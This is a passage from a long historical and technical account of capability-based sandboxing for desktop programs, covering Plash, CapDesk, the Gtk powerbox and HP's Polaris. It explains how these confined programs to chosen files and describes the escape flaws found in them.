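Other commands failed even when the user typed them correctly. Leonard (2006), in *chown and make install*, tried to install GNU Hello, a tiny demonstration program, with `make 'install' => .`. The installer copied the file, then made a system call to change its owner, with values that mean "leave the owner as it is". Plash had no version of that call and returned an error, so `make` stopped. Three days later Seaborn (2006), in *chown and make install*, replied with a version that reports success when the call changes nothing and an error otherwise. `make` had earlier quit over a similarly pointless call to set its user ID, a problem Seaborn dealt with in version 1.9.

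`pola-run` also failed when Leonard used it to unpack an archive with `tar`, supplying the archive through `<`. The command hung and used all of the processor's time. In *Plash 1.18 released*, Seaborn (2007) attributed this to a fault in how Plash passed on input from a file. The fault affected a shell feature that already gives a program a single open file without its name. Leonard had also granted `tar` read access to the entire file tree, a small sign that people may grant broad access when they just want a command to run.

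Bug reports and one enthusiast's blog post are weak evidence of how most people would have coped with Plash, because they come from programmers who were testing alpha software and already liked the idea. Leonard called Plash "a bit buggy" but still thought it had "lots of promise". The reports and the post do show that a skilled user could work out the notation, and that he ran into missing system calls as well as missing marks.

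In December 2005 Seaborn renamed the shell `pola-shell`, to distinguish it from Plash as a whole, and announced that he was giving it less emphasis. In *Plash 1.15*, Seaborn (2005) says graphical programs seemed more promising "because it doesn't require changing the user interface much". People already picked files in dialogs, but at the command line they had to learn the arrow and the plus sign. This is a good argument for word processors, but it does not apply to `gcc` or `make`, which have no dialog to replace.

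## How Plash enforced those limits, and where they failed

Linux in 2005 had no simple way for an ordinary user to run a program with a few chosen files and nothing else. Unix features made for sandboxing, such as FreeBSD's Capsicum and OpenBSD's pledge, arrived comparatively late, according to *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* (2017). Seaborn used two older features, user numbers and `chroot`, along with a modified C library, the shared code through which most Linux programs make requests of the operating system. The two older features removed nearly all of a program's access to files, and the library restored some of it.

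### From the request to the open file

Suppose that Maria types `cat letter.txt` in the Plash shell. Several things happen before her letter appears on the screen:

1. The shell builds a tree of names for this run of `cat`. It attaches the default system directories, and the real letter at `/home/maria/letter.txt`. The `/home` and `/home/maria` in this tree are fabricated. They exist only in a separate process, the file server, and contain only what leads to the letter.
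2. Plash starts a process under a user number that belongs to nobody on the machine. It uses `chroot` to confine the process to an almost empty directory. This directory holds the dynamic linker, which loads programs and joins them to their libraries, and very little else.
3. The linker needs `cat`'s program file and the C library, and neither is in the empty directory. It requests them from the file server over a socket, a two-way channel between processes, and the server sends back open descriptors.
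4. `cat` starts and calls the library's `open` function with the name `letter.txt`. An ordinary C library would pass the name to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Plash's library sends it to the file server.
5. The file server runs with Maria's access. It looks the name up in `cat`'s tree, opens the real letter for reading and sends the descriptor back through the socket.
6. `cat` reads from the descriptor as it would on any Linux system.

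Plash reroutes only the calls that involve file names. Seaborn (2005) notes in *RFS* that the most frequent system calls (requests to the kernel), such as `read` and `write`, are unchanged, so most programs lose little speed.

The early design described on Plash's Savannah project page ran every program as `nobody`, a Unix account for processes with few rights. But programs that share a user ID can send each other signals, including the one that kills a process. By the time Leonard tried Plash, it picked a new random user ID for each process to prevent this.

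A tampered `cat` would meet these obstacles:

| What the tampered `cat` tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Opening Maria's private key through Plash's library | The file server finds no such name in `cat`'s tree |
| Bypassing the library and calling the kernel directly | The kernel searches the almost empty directory |
| Loading an ordinary C library in place of Plash's | The kernel searches the almost empty directory |
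| Killing Maria's text editor | The kernel refuses, because the user numbers differ |

Plash's security therefore does not depend on programs using its library. In *Patches for enabling Plash to build its modified glibc*, Seaborn (2005) explains that the library never takes authority away from a process and is there "only for giving it back". A statically linked program, which contains its own copy of the C library, calls the kernel directly and finds nothing, so it does not work under Plash, but it gains no access either.

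The tree of names also let Plash attach files and directories more flexibly than Linux could. Linux could attach one directory in place of another, but the change applied to the whole machine and the directory being replaced had to exist already. Plan 9, a research system from Bell Labs, let each process have its own arrangement, but it also needed an existing directory. According to Seaborn, Plash gives each program its own tree and can attach single files as well as directories at any path, even one that doesn't exist yet. From version 1.9, the tree could also change while the program ran, which a file dialog would need.

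Like Plash, the sandbox that Garfinkel and colleagues describe in *Ostia* (2004) puts a helper process between a program and its files. They call this a delegating architecture. Their previous sandbox, a version of Janus, was a filter that allowed or refused each request the program itself made to the kernel. After building both kinds, they concluded that delegation was much simpler and gave more flexibility and assurance.

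### Why preloading a library was not enough

Linux has an easier way to replace library functions. If a user names a library in the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD`, the dynamic linker loads it before the others, and a program that calls `open` will normally get that library's version. When Seaborn looked for someone to sponsor Plash in Debian, a Linux distribution, the Debian developer Steve Langasek asked why Plash did not use `LD_PRELOAD`.

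Seaborn answered that Plash had to replace every call that uses a file name, including those the C library makes internally. In version 2.2.5 of glibc, the GNU C library, a preloaded library could still intercept the internal calls. By version 2.3.3, many of them no longer went through the linker, and glibc made others directly at the point of use. The linker was a greater difficulty because it has to fetch the program and its libraries over the socket, which meant changing the linker itself.

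Another Debian developer had the same problem with mooix, a project with a similar but narrower security model, and agreed that wrapping `open` was "horrendous". Plash eventually built its own glibc from source, so it had to include about 13 megabytes of glibc code alongside 200 kilobytes of its own.

Langasek also asked whether a user could escape by unsetting the variable or supplying another library. Either would defeat a sandbox that relied on preloading, but under Plash the program could then reach only the empty directory.

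Seaborn could have changed the kernel instead, as a sandbox called systrace did. He argued that modifying a library meant users didn't have to recompile the kernel, reboot, or trust a patch that could affect the whole machine. The library also changed less than the kernel from one version to the next.

Plash's imitation of a normal environment was imperfect. It runs programs under a user number other than the user's own, so its library reports the number of the person running the shell instead. Seaborn added this for a tool that opens files in a running Emacs editor, because the tool looks for a socket whose name contains the user's number. He later wondered whether it had been worth the trouble. Programs that read `/proc/self`, where the kernel presents information about the current process, failed. Seaborn (2009) acknowledges in *What does NaCl mean for Plash?* that the design made `/proc`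 hard to imitate and that some programs needed patches.

### The case against ptrace

Debuggers on Linux use an interface called `ptrace` to stop and inspect other programs. A sandbox can use it to stop a program at every system call, whatever C library the program uses. If Plash had used `ptrace`, it would not have needed its own glibc and could have run statically linked programs.

The main objection to `ptrace` is that it is slow, because the kernel has to switch from the program to the monitor and back at each call, even for a harmless `read`. A reader of Seaborn's blog raised this in 2009 to explain why Plash did without `ptrace`, and it has remained a problem. The sandbox gVisor had a version based on `ptrace`, and *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced a replacement whose main advantage was speed. *Making `syscall´ a Privilege not a Right* (2024) still lists the extra switches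 as a source of high overhead. Plash slows down opening a file but not reading it, which is a better trade-off for most programs.

Reliability was a second concern. David Wagner, writing to the Linux kernel developers in 2009, listed problems he had found ten years before:

- A monitored program can start a child, and the child may run for a moment before the monitor attaches to it.
- `ptrace` uses signals for its own purposes, so programs that wait for signals from their children may behave differently.
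- If the monitor crashes, the program carries on with no checks at all.
- Wagner could find no good way to stop a forbidden call from going ahead.

Wagner had not checked whether these problems persisted. The crash is the clearest contrast with Plash, where a program that loses its file server is still confined to an empty directory and cannot open any new files.

A program that does several things at once can also create a race. A monitor may approve a file name in the program's memory, and another part of the program may then change the name before the kernel reads it. Plash avoids this because the file server receives its own copy of the name and opens the file itself.

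Because `chroot` needs an administrator, an ordinary user could not install Plash alone. In June 2007 Seaborn mentioned plans, though not for the near future, to replace the `chroot` arrangement with `ptrace`, which would work from an unprivileged account. Eighteen months later Plash still did not use `ptrace`.

### Directories and the way back up

A program confined to part of the file tree by `chroot` can escape if it holds a descriptor for a directory outside that part, whereas a descriptor for an ordinary file gives it only that file. The program can call `fchdir` to make the open directory its current directory, then climb through `..`, the Unix name for the parent directory, to the real top of the file tree. In 2004, a contributor to the Linux kernel list who signed as Alan warned that accidentally passing a program a directory descriptor was enough to let it out.

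The file server therefore never gives a program a real directory descriptor. In *Plash 1.10*, Seaborn (2005) explains that when a program opens a directory, the library gives it a dummy descriptor for `/dev/null` and records the descriptor's number in a table, with a reference to a directory object in the file server. If the program calls `fchdir`, the library looks up the number and uses the object. Common commands such as `rm -r` and `mkdir -p` need `fchdir`.

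Copies of a dummy descriptor lose the link to the directory, and so do descriptors that a program keeps when it runs another program in its place. A complete solution would have replaced all descriptors with Plash's own. Seaborn had considered that in version 1.8 and thought it dangerous. If he overlooked one call, the kernel would treat Plash's descriptor number as one of its own, and the program might use the wrong file. Overlooking a call that takes a file name is much less harmful, because the kernel can find almost no files by name.

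Plash also had to interpret `..` carefully. Suppose Maria gives a program her directory `Photos/Italy` under the name `/in`. The directory above `/in` is `/` in the program's namespace, but `Photos` on the disk. If `/in/..` led to `Photos`, the program would get all her photographs, though she had granted only the ones from Italy.

Plash solves this by storing the path to a program's current directory as a list of directory objects. For a program in `/a/b`, the list contains the objects for `/a/b`, `/a` and `/`, in that order, and `..` moves one place along it. A directory object has no fixed parent, so it can appear in several places in several namespaces.

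Shapiro, Miller's co-author, made a broader complaint in an October 2005 discussion of the Hurd, the GNU Project's kernel. He called the concept of `..` "completely broken" because it assumes that every directory has at most one parent. Marcus Brinkmann replied that symbolic links seemed to create extra parents too.

Under Plash, a program that enters a directory and then goes to `..` returns to the directory it came from, even if someone has moved the directory it entered in the meantime. On ordinary Unix, the program would end up in the moved directory's new parent.

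### A planted symbolic link

A symbolic link stores another file's name as text rather than a reference to the file. Anyone who can create files in a directory can therefore create a link there to any path, even one they can't access.

If Maria typed `cat link.txt`, the Plash shell followed the link and granted read access to both the link and its target. It did not do this for names after the arrow until August 2005, when version 1.11 completed the feature because the tool for passing files to XEmacs needed it. In the release notes for that version, Seaborn wrote that he now considered following links more dangerous than he had previously thought.

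The danger arises when somebody runs a command twice, as programmers do all day with a compiler:

1. Maria types `gcc -c foo.c => -o foo.o + .`, and her copy of `gcc` is malicious. The arrow lets it replace `foo.o`.
2. `gcc` leaves a symbolic link there, named `foo.o`, that contains the text `/`.
3. Maria corrects a mistake in `foo.c` and runs the same command again.
4. The shell, which has all of Maria's access, follows the link and grants `gcc` write access to the root directory.

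`gcc` can now change any file that Maria can change. Seaborn's own verdict was that this would render the shell's security "useless".

Maria typed the same name both times and meant the same file, but the program had changed which file the name led to. This made the shell a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The case for treating designation as permission depends on programs being unable to fake a user's choice, but here a program could fake the user's next choice.

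Seaborn thought part of the problem was inherent in links that store text. He considered replacing them with links that hold real references, but these would be hard to build on existing Unix file systems and would not help with the symbolic links already on people's disks. More simply, he proposed that the shell tell the user when an argument was a link and offer to replace it with the target's name. Maria would then see that `foo.o` was now a link to `/`. This works only if she looks, and he thought the shell would need graphical features to make it usable.

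### Hard links in a shared directory

On Unix, a file exists separately from its names and can have several. Each extra name, called a hard link, leads directly to the file, so it stores no path that an attacker could later redirect. But hard links also offered a way past Plash's limits, which took two attackers to use.

On 2 January 2007, Richard Thrippleton reported the flaw to Plash's mailing list after confirming it in version 1.17. Suppose Tom has an account on Maria's machine and creates a hard link to her `.bashrc` in `/tmp`, the directory all users share for temporary files. Unix let him do this because he could reach the file by name, as users could in most home directories, but he still cannot alter the file.

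Maria then runs a program under Plash and grants it `/tmp`, which many programs require. If an attacker has taken control of the program, the attacker can use Tom's link to add a command to `.bashrc`, and Maria's next shell will run it.

Neither Tom nor the program could have done this alone:

| Attempt to write to `.bashrc` | Is there a path to the file? | Does the owner check pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
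| By Tom, through his link | Yes | No, Maria owns the file | Refused |
| By the program, before Tom makes the link | No | Yes, the file server acts as Maria | Refused |
| By the program, after Tom makes the link | Yes | Yes, the file server acts as Maria | Allowed |

Seaborn confirmed the flaw and traced it to "the problem of mixing two security models". Unix labels each file with an owner and permission bits, and checks these with little regard to the path by which a program reached the file. Plash controls the paths and ignores the labels. Either method can work if it applies to everybody on the machine. Here Tom could add a path because Unix does not treat paths as grants of access, and the program could use that path because Plash does.

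A flaw that Seaborn had fixed in version 1.17 seems to have had the same origin. A program in the sandbox could have the file server label a file as setuid. The file server acts as Maria and the label still takes effect outside Plash, so another user could presumably run that file with her access. The fix stopped the file server from setting this label.

For `/tmp`, Seaborn proposed to add at last the private directory he had already considered in 2005. He had no such simple answer for other shared directories. These were the options he set out:

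- Plash could warn the user, or refuse, when she grants a directory that other people can write to. This would miss any such directories further down.
- The file server could refuse to enter those directories. An administrator running Plash would then lose access to every ordinary user's files.
- The file server could enter them but withhold any file that the other people could not open themselves. Seaborn was unsure how to handle groups, or how to make the check without leaving a gap between checking and opening.
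- Unix itself could stop users from making hard links to other people's files.

Thrippleton was reluctant to change Unix because some program might depend on the old behaviour. He suggested instead treating any file with more than one name as suspect. He believed that AppArmor, a Linux security system that also controls access by path, did something similar. But AppArmor works inside the kernel, where it is easier to check the number of names and open the file in a single step.

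Hopwood, another participant, objected that this did not fit the capability model and distinguished two faults. First, a confined program should not share a writable directory with a hostile user. Second, Tom, who has no right to write to `.bashrc`, should not be able to pass that right to anyone else. The second fault comes from Unix, where a user can name a file without having rights to it.

Plash's own objects prevent a program from turning read access to a file into write access by giving the file a new name. If a user grants a program read-only access to a file, the program receives a restricted stand-in for it. If the program then tries to link the stand-in into a directory it can write to, the link fails because the directory object does not recognise the stand-in.

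### The terminal, the network and the display

In March 2007 Seaborn found that a program could escape Plash without using any of the user's files. Plash let every program open `/dev/tty`, the user's terminal, and Linux had a system call that inserted characters into a terminal's input as if somebody had typed them. A program could use it to insert a command, which the user's shell would run with all of her access when it next read from the terminal.

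If that shell was Plash's own, the command could presumably begin with the two exclamation marks that switch off the restrictions. *CVE-2007-1400 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that the flaw let local users "execute arbitrary commands". In *TTY ioctl() vulnerability*, Seaborn (2007) proposed giving programs a plain socket or pipe instead of the terminal, because these carry text but do not accept the dangerous call. The list of files granted to a program correctly described its permission, but access to the terminal gave it far wider authority.

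Plash never limited access to the network. A network connection has no name in the file tree, so an empty root directory does not prevent a program from opening one. A tampered `gcc` that can read Maria's private key can also send it to another machine. In December 2009, Seaborn wrote that Plash still could not block network access or limit it.

The kernel developers were then discussing a proposal to let a process switch off its own network access. Seaborn (2009) replied that this was not very useful without a similar way to switch off access to files, "usually a more important source of authority". That ranking is fair for a program that has nothing private to send, but network access matters more for a word processor, which reads private documents and could send them out.

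A reader of Seaborn's blog suggested building a Plash-like system on seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts a process to a few system calls. At the time, seccomp blocked the calls that pass descriptors through a socket, which would have cut the program off from the file server. The reader imagined a looser version that allowed those calls. Plash also set no limits on processor time or memory, so a program could bring the machine to a standstill without opening any files.

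The display was the largest gap for graphical programs. X11, the standard display system on Linux, let any connected program read what the user typed into another program, copy the screen and send key presses to another program's window. A game under Plash with no access to Maria's files could type a command into an open terminal window, and the shell there would run it as though she had typed it. Polaris had a similar problem, because Windows programs could interfere with one another by sending messages.

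A program can reach the display through a socket on the same machine, so cutting off the network would not have helped. In *setrlimit(RLIMIT_NETWORK) vs. prctl(???)*, Denis-Courmont (2009) raised this objection to the kernel proposal, which allowed for such connections.

Seaborn planned a proxy process between each program and the display to stop programs from interfering with each other. Until it existed, a user who wanted to edit a document in a graphical editor had to give the editor access to the display, which could undo the limits on files.

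## Granting access through the file dialog in CapDesk and Gtk

When Maria opens a document from a program's File menu, a shell has no command line to read, so the program has to get access through the dialog in which she picks the file. A trusted process outside the program has to run this dialog, called a powerbox, because a program that controlled the dialog could report a choice she never made.

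### From the menu to the open file

Suppose that Maria is using a spreadsheet program that has no access to her documents, and she chooses Open:

1. The program sends the powerbox a message requesting a file.
2. The powerbox, which runs with all of Maria's access, shows her a dialog that lists her files. The program cannot see the list.
3. Maria picks `budget.xls` and clicks OK.
4. The powerbox gives the program access to `budget.xls` and reports which file she chose.
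5. The program opens the file. If Maria had clicked Cancel, it would have gained nothing.

This looks like any other Open dialog to Maria. Seaborn (2005), in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, supposes that the spreadsheet came from the internet and exploits a bug in Gnumeric, a Linux spreadsheet program. On an ordinary system, the attacker could read the user's login keys from the `.ssh` directory and send them away. With a powerbox, the attacker can change the spreadsheet and make a file dialog appear, but can't read the keys unless the user picks them. Seaborn sees no reason why the user would do so when a dialog appears "out of the blue".

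A program can still draw a fake dialog, but clicking in it grants nothing. Roesner and colleagues say the same of fake copies of their permission buttons. Fake input is more dangerous. On X11, programs can send each other key presses, so a malicious program could in principle request a real dialog and then operate it itself.

Seaborn's design also prevents a program from filling in the complete path of a file to open, though the program may suggest a starting directory and a default file name. If a program could fill in the whole path, a user who pressed OK out of habit might grant access to a file she had not looked at.

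The user also needs to know which program is requesting a file. If Maria has a word processor and a downloaded game open and the game requests a file, she may think the word processor did and pick her tax return. Plash let whoever started a program give it a "pet name", presumably for the dialog to display, so the program could not pass itself off as another. Seaborn also planned to let the dialog attach to the requesting program's window.

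A name in a title bar helps only if people read it. Roesner and colleagues gave 139 people a task where copy and paste buttons could have false labels, while text beside the cursor correctly described each button. Sixty-one percent of participants reported not noticing the text, and the false labels succeeded in 87% of the attack trials. A title bar is a different cue, but this result is a reason to attach the dialog to the right window rather than rely on a name.

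### What CapDesk gave a program

Programs for CapDesk, called caplets, had to be written in E. In most languages, any part of a program can call a library function to open a file by name. E has no such globally available function. An object can act only on objects it holds references to, and it can get a reference to an existing object only from something that already has one. A caplet therefore starts with only the references CapDesk gives it. When the user picks a file, CapDesk sends the caplet a reference to that file, so CapDesk doesn't need a file server or a specially built tree of names.

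Miller and colleagues explain the stages with an imaginary email program, CapMail:

- **When the user sets it up**, she gives it some fixed access, such as a connection to her mail server. She has to trust its authors not to misuse this.
- **At launch**, CapDesk hands all of this access to one small startup module. In a well-written caplet, the module does little except load the others and give each the part it needs.
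- **While it runs**, the user adds files by double-clicking them, picking them in a dialog or dragging them.

The startup module makes it possible to restrict parts of a program as well as the whole program. CapMail would use libraries written by other people, and a cryptography library does not need the user's address book. An E library receives only the references that its caller passes to it, whereas a library under Plash could use everything its program could.

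If somebody emailed Maria a caplet, CapMail could have CapDesk launch it. The attachment would run with only the access she gave it through her own actions. This addresses worms that spread because people ran attachments they meant to read, although a caplet could still prompt her for a file, and she might pick one.

CapDesk needed all of the user's access to hand out parts of it, so a flaw in CapDesk could expose everything she had. A program run outside CapDesk also kept all of her access and could undermine CapDesk's protections. Because hardly any programs were written in E at the time, this was a serious limitation. Miller describes how CapDesk could pass programs such as Excel to Polaris, but nobody had yet joined the two systems.

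### The DarpaBrowser and its security review

Combex tested protection inside a program with the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written as a caplet. Its renderer, the part that displays pages, could be a plug-in the user did not trust. This was a demanding test because a renderer has to process pages written by strangers. In an ordinary browser of the time, a hostile renderer would have had all of the user's access. The DarpaBrowser could also launch downloaded caplets with only the access the user granted. Miller calls it a proof of concept, not a practical browser.

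The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a security review of E, CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser. David Wagner and E. Dean Tribble carried out the review and published it in 2002 as *A Security Analysis of the Combex DarpaBrowser Architecture*. Miller writes in his thesis that they found "many vulnerabilities" and explained the implications, but he does not list the flaws or say how many were in the design and how many in the code.

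E ran on Java and used Java's libraries, which were not written with capabilities in mind. Its developers therefore "tamed" each library by blocking the parts that would give a caller too much access. If they overlooked a function, a renderer might escape through it, but they could block that function and keep the design. The design itself would be flawed if the browser could not display a page without giving the renderer something dangerous. Miller cites the review when he discusses taming, and says only that the method gives "some confidence, under some circumstances".

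Tribble had published with Miller as early as 1987, and Miller later thanked him for helping to keep E's development going, so he was not a complete outsider. His review found many flaws, so it was evidently more than a formality. It shows that someone examined the system closely, but not that CapDesk was secure.

### Replacing the Gtk file dialog

Few people would rewrite their programs in E, so Seaborn tried to make existing Linux programs use a powerbox. He had already done this for the text editor Emacs by replacing `read-file-name`, the function it uses to get a file name from the user. Gtk was a more useful target because many graphical programs on Linux got their windows, buttons and file dialogs from it.

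Gtk's file dialog was also much harder to change. Seaborn wanted the file dialog to work like a function call, in which the program makes a request and waits for an answer. The Qt toolkit and Windows both offered dialogs of this kind. But in Gtk, a file dialog is a kind of window, and a program can manipulate it like any other window, even while the user is choosing a file. If the dialog belongs to another process, the program no longer has a window to manipulate.

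Plash 1.15, released in December 2005, gave programs a stand-in object in place of the file dialog. Most operations on it did nothing. When a program called `gtk_widget_show` to display the dialog, the stand-in sent a message to the powerbox instead. Calling `gtk_dialog_run` sent the same message and waited for the reply. The powerbox added the file the user chose to the program's file namespace, and the program opened it by name as usual.

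Seaborn tested this with Leafpad, a simple text editor, and found that Leafpad could not save over an existing file. Leafpad first asks for confirmation in a box that belongs to the file dialog. Gtk requires the owner of such a box to be a window. The stand-in for the dialog was not a window, so the box never appeared and Leafpad kept waiting for an answer. Seaborn copied the Gtk function into his own library and relaxed the check, though he expected other programs to run into similar problems.

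This repair relied on Leafpad to show the warning, which is adequate only if the program is honest. A malicious editor could suggest saving the file as `.bashrc` in Maria's home directory and omit the warning. To protect her, the powerbox itself would have to warn her before granting write access to an existing file.

`LD_PRELOAD` loaded the replacement library. This method had been inadequate for Plash's C library, but it was adequate here because security did not depend on it. A program that avoided the replacement would get Gtk's ordinary dialog, which ran with the program's own limited access, so picking a file there would not give the program any more access. Seaborn (2005), in *Announce*, starts Leafpad with a `pola-run` command that preloads the library and sets the pet name. The command lets Leafpad use system files, the display and the powerbox, but none of the user's documents.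 Maria could therefore start the editor before deciding what to edit, which the Plash shell could not offer without a dialog.

Leafpad worked in this first version. Gnumeric had problems because the stand-in did not yet send all the notifications that a Gtk dialog sends to its program. The March 2006 rewrite also worked with Firefox and Inkscape. In December 2008, however, Seaborn (2008) wrote in *file selector abstraction (GUI) (libfileselector.so)* that the powerbox worked with many applications but not with Firefox, which loaded Gtk in a way that bypassed the replacement functions. By then he was working on a change to Gtk itself, with a separate library to carry the messages. One version of that library used D-Bus, a standard way for Linux desktop programs to communicate.

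### Objections on the Gtk mailing list

None of the participants in the exchange disputed that programs had too much access, but they disagreed about where to make the change. Mena Quintero pointed out that Gtk already had an internal interface for file choosers, which Seaborn could implement without creating a window. Seaborn had tried this, but Gtk did not publish the definitions outside programmers needed, and the interface depended on another, undocumented interface.

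Mena Quintero's second suggestion was to have a separate process handle Gtk's file operations and refuse requests for directories such as `.ssh`. Seaborn replied that Plash could already refuse requests, but still needed a way to learn which files the user had chosen.

Mike Hearn, who was writing a dissertation on splitting programs into separately protected processes, thought the change was too fundamental to layer over an existing system and advised Seaborn to build a modified copy of Gtk instead. Seaborn answered that preloading worked with any compatible version of Gtk and meant users didn't have to rebuild it. He hoped Gtk would eventually adopt the code. The trouble with Firefox three years later supports Hearn's view, and by then Seaborn was also moving to a patch.

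Hearn also proposed a design that did not need Plash. The powerbox would open the file and send the program a descriptor, and the program would receive a name such as `/proc/self/fd/7`. Linux lets a process reach its own open files through such names. Hearn conceded that the program would then show the wrong name in its title bar. Seaborn considered this "quite a big problem". Many programs also use the name to work out a file's type or to suggest a name for a copy.

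Seaborn had technical doubts too. Opening such a name creates a new descriptor with its own position in the file, rather than a duplicate of the original. He also suspected, but had not tested, that the kernel would check the program's user ID and refuse to open the file, because Plash ran programs under IDs that did not own the user's files. Even if the program could open the file, something would still have to take away its other access, which Plash already did.

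### Cameras, location and the clipboard

Roesner and colleagues applied the principle of the powerbox to more than files. In their design, a trusted program called a resource monitor controls each resource, such as the camera, and supplies the buttons that apps place in their windows. An app that needs a photograph includes the camera monitor's button, and when the user presses it, the monitor takes a picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot keep the permission and use it later when the camera points at something else.

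Other resources need access for longer, and the design distinguishes four durations:

| Duration | Example | Uses among 100 Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Taking a photograph | 89, counted together with sessions |
| A session | Following the user's location during a journey | Counted above |
| On a schedule | Copying files to a backup every 12 hours | 11 |
| Permanent | Intercepting outgoing calls | 12 |

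Ninety-one of the 100 apps needed only the first two kinds. Roesner and colleagues estimate that five apps would still need permanent access if apps could get scheduled access and some could display content without reading it.

The system gives a program the copied text only when the user presses a trusted Paste button or types Ctrl-V. More than 40% of the 139 people surveyed believed that the clipboard already worked this way, but on the systems of the time programs could read it without the user pasting.

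Some tasks, such as taking a photograph tagged with its location, need two resources at once. A single button can grant access to both, but only if the system's developers have approved that combination. Otherwise an app that needed the camera could offer a button that also granted access to everything else.

It may also be unclear which program gets access when a user clicks a button inside another program's window. An advertisement on a news page could include a location button and make it look like part of the page. By default, therefore, only the outermost program can include these buttons, though it can let the programs inside it include them too. The design does not help someone who has installed a fake Facebook app, believing it to be real.

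The team built the system into ServiceOS, a research operating system. Each new monitor took 30 to 285 lines of code, and an add-in of about 145 lines connected Microsoft Word to the clipboard, the camera and the file picker. Dragging an item was about as fast as on Windows. The adaptation was much easier than Seaborn's, although he was trying to support programs without changing them.

App designers would lose some freedom over appearance. In the Android apps, 73% of the relevant buttons differed from a standard version only in colour or size, and the others would have needed a redesign or special approval. These figures show that the design was practical to build, but neither survey measured how people would fare with it over months of ordinary use. In *AUDACIOUS* (2016), Ringer, Grossman and Roesner later pursued the same approach on unmodified operating systems.

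### Recent files, backups, projects and thumbnails

A powerbox fits best when the user opens one document, edits it and saves it. Several common features of desktop programs don't follow that pattern.

Suppose Maria restarts her word processor and clicks `letter.txt` in its list of recent files. The word processor drew the list, so the system cannot distinguish her click from a request the program made up. If earlier grants stay in force, the click works, but the program gradually gains access to every document she has opened with it. The powerbox could keep the list instead. Roesner and colleagues built something similar for forms, a trusted text box that remembers the user's earlier entries and gives the program only the text she finally enters. A recent-files menu could work the same way, but existing programs would have to give up their own menus.

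Automatic backups are a problem even with a single document. Many editors keep the previous version beside the original under a name such as `letter.txt~`, or write a temporary file and rename it over the old one. Both operations fail under a strict grant because Maria picked only `letter.txt`. The program could keep backups in a private directory, but Maria might not find them there, and the program would still have a copy of her letter after the grant ended. Having the trusted process make the backup avoids both problems.

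A program that backs up the whole disk must read everything each time it runs, though scheduled access can limit it to running every 12 hours. It does not need to change the originals, so read-only access would at least prevent it from damaging them.

For projects of many files, such as a website or a program's source code, the practical choice is to let the user pick a directory. As with recursive commands, this exposes little if each project has its own directory, but a great deal if Maria works in her downloads folder. The file format can also reduce the number of grants needed. A word-processor document with embedded pictures needs one grant, while a web page with forty separate images needs forty-one, or one for the directory that contains them all.

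Thumbnails can put the trusted dialog itself at risk. Gtk let a program draw its own preview of the highlighted file, but under a powerbox the program can't do this because it has no access to the file until the user chooses it. If the powerbox draws the previews instead, it has to decode pictures from strangers while holding all of Maria's access. A malicious image that exploits a bug in the decoder could then take over the process meant to protect her files.

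A safer powerbox would start a separate decoder for each picture, with read access to only that file, and accept only a small image in return. Roesner and colleagues divide their file picker in a similar way. Each program that stores content displays its own items inside the picker, and the chosen item goes straight to the program that requested it, so the picker never has access to the item. A photo organiser that shows every picture in its own window gains little from this arrangement, because it still needs the whole picture directory.

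## Polaris: limiting ordinary Windows programs, and what its users did

Polaris brought the powerbox to programs that its designers could not rewrite or rebuild, such as Microsoft Excel. CapDesk ran only programs written in E, and Plash depended on a modified C library. Polaris instead started each program in a separate Windows account with few rights, and left both Windows XP and the programs unchanged.

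A small team at HP Labs in Palo Alto, the Virus Safe Computing Initiative, developed Polaris to contain viruses that arrive in email attachments, web pages with scripts, or documents with macros (small programs stored inside a document). Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) explain in *Polaris* that such viruses need no bug in Excel or Windows, because every program can already do whatever its user can do. Security advisories of the time recommended not launching attachments, disabling macros and turning off scripting. Stiegler and colleagues call the result "feature starvation". They wanted to let people use these features again without risking all their files.

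### From the double-click to the open spreadsheet

Suppose a supplier emails Maria a spreadsheet, `prices.xls`, and she saves it among her documents. She has already set up Polaris to handle Excel. When she double-clicks the icon, this happens:

1. Polaris copies `prices.xls` to a folder that the restricted account can reach.
2. It starts a synchronizer, a process that keeps the copy and the original the same.
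3. It starts Excel in the restricted account, with the copy open.
4. When Maria saves a change, Excel writes to the copy, and the synchronizer carries the change over to the original.

Windows enforces the restriction by checking each file request against the account that the process runs under. Excel no longer runs under Maria's account, so the same check that keeps her colleagues out of her files also keeps Excel out. Polaris therefore needed no equivalent of Plash's file server or its almost empty directory.

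Excel's installation endowment, an idea that Polaris took over from CapDesk, includes a place for temporary files.

If the supplier's spreadsheet contains a macro virus, the restricted account changes what the virus can do:

| What the virus tries | In ordinary Excel | In Excel under the Polaris beta |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the open spreadsheet | Succeeds | Succeeds, and the synchronizer copies the change to the original |
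| Reading Maria's tax return | Succeeds | Fails |
| Adding a program to the folder of things that start at log-on | Succeeds | Fails |
| Changing the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings | Succeeds wherever Maria has access | Succeeds only in the restricted account's own part |
| Sending commands to another program's window | Succeeds | Fails |
| Sending the open spreadsheet to a competitor | Succeeds | Succeeds |

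Microsoft took a different approach in Windows Vista, which it planned to release in early 2007. Vista made it easier to work from an account without administrator powers, which protects system files. Stiegler and colleagues object that this does little to protect the user's own data. Identity thieves have no interest in system files, and ransomware encrypts the user's documents so that attackers can demand payment for the key.

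### Why Polaris copied the file

Polaris could have left `prices.xls` where it was and added the restricted account to the file's access control list, in which Windows records what each account may do with the file. Stiegler and colleagues give two reasons for not doing so.

Many programs, including Microsoft Word, create temporary files in the same directory as the document. They would work properly only if the restricted account could write to the whole directory, which would greatly increase the damage a virus could do. Automatic backups cause the same problem for any system that strictly limits a program to a single file. Copying the document to a separate folder avoids the problem, because Word can create any files it needs there.

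The other reason is that Maria often has permission to edit a file on a network share, a directory that several people reach over an office network, but not to change the file's access list. Copying the file requires only the access she already has.

The copy also separates permission from authority. Excel has permission to write to the copy but not to the original. It still has the authority to change the original, because the synchronizer passes its changes on. The synchronizer corresponds to Alice in Miller and Shapiro's example and Excel to Bob, except that changes also flow back.

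If the machine crashes, the synchronizer stops and Excel automatically loses its authority over the original. If Polaris had edited the access list instead, the extra entry would have stayed on the disk after a crash, and Polaris would have had to find and remove it later.

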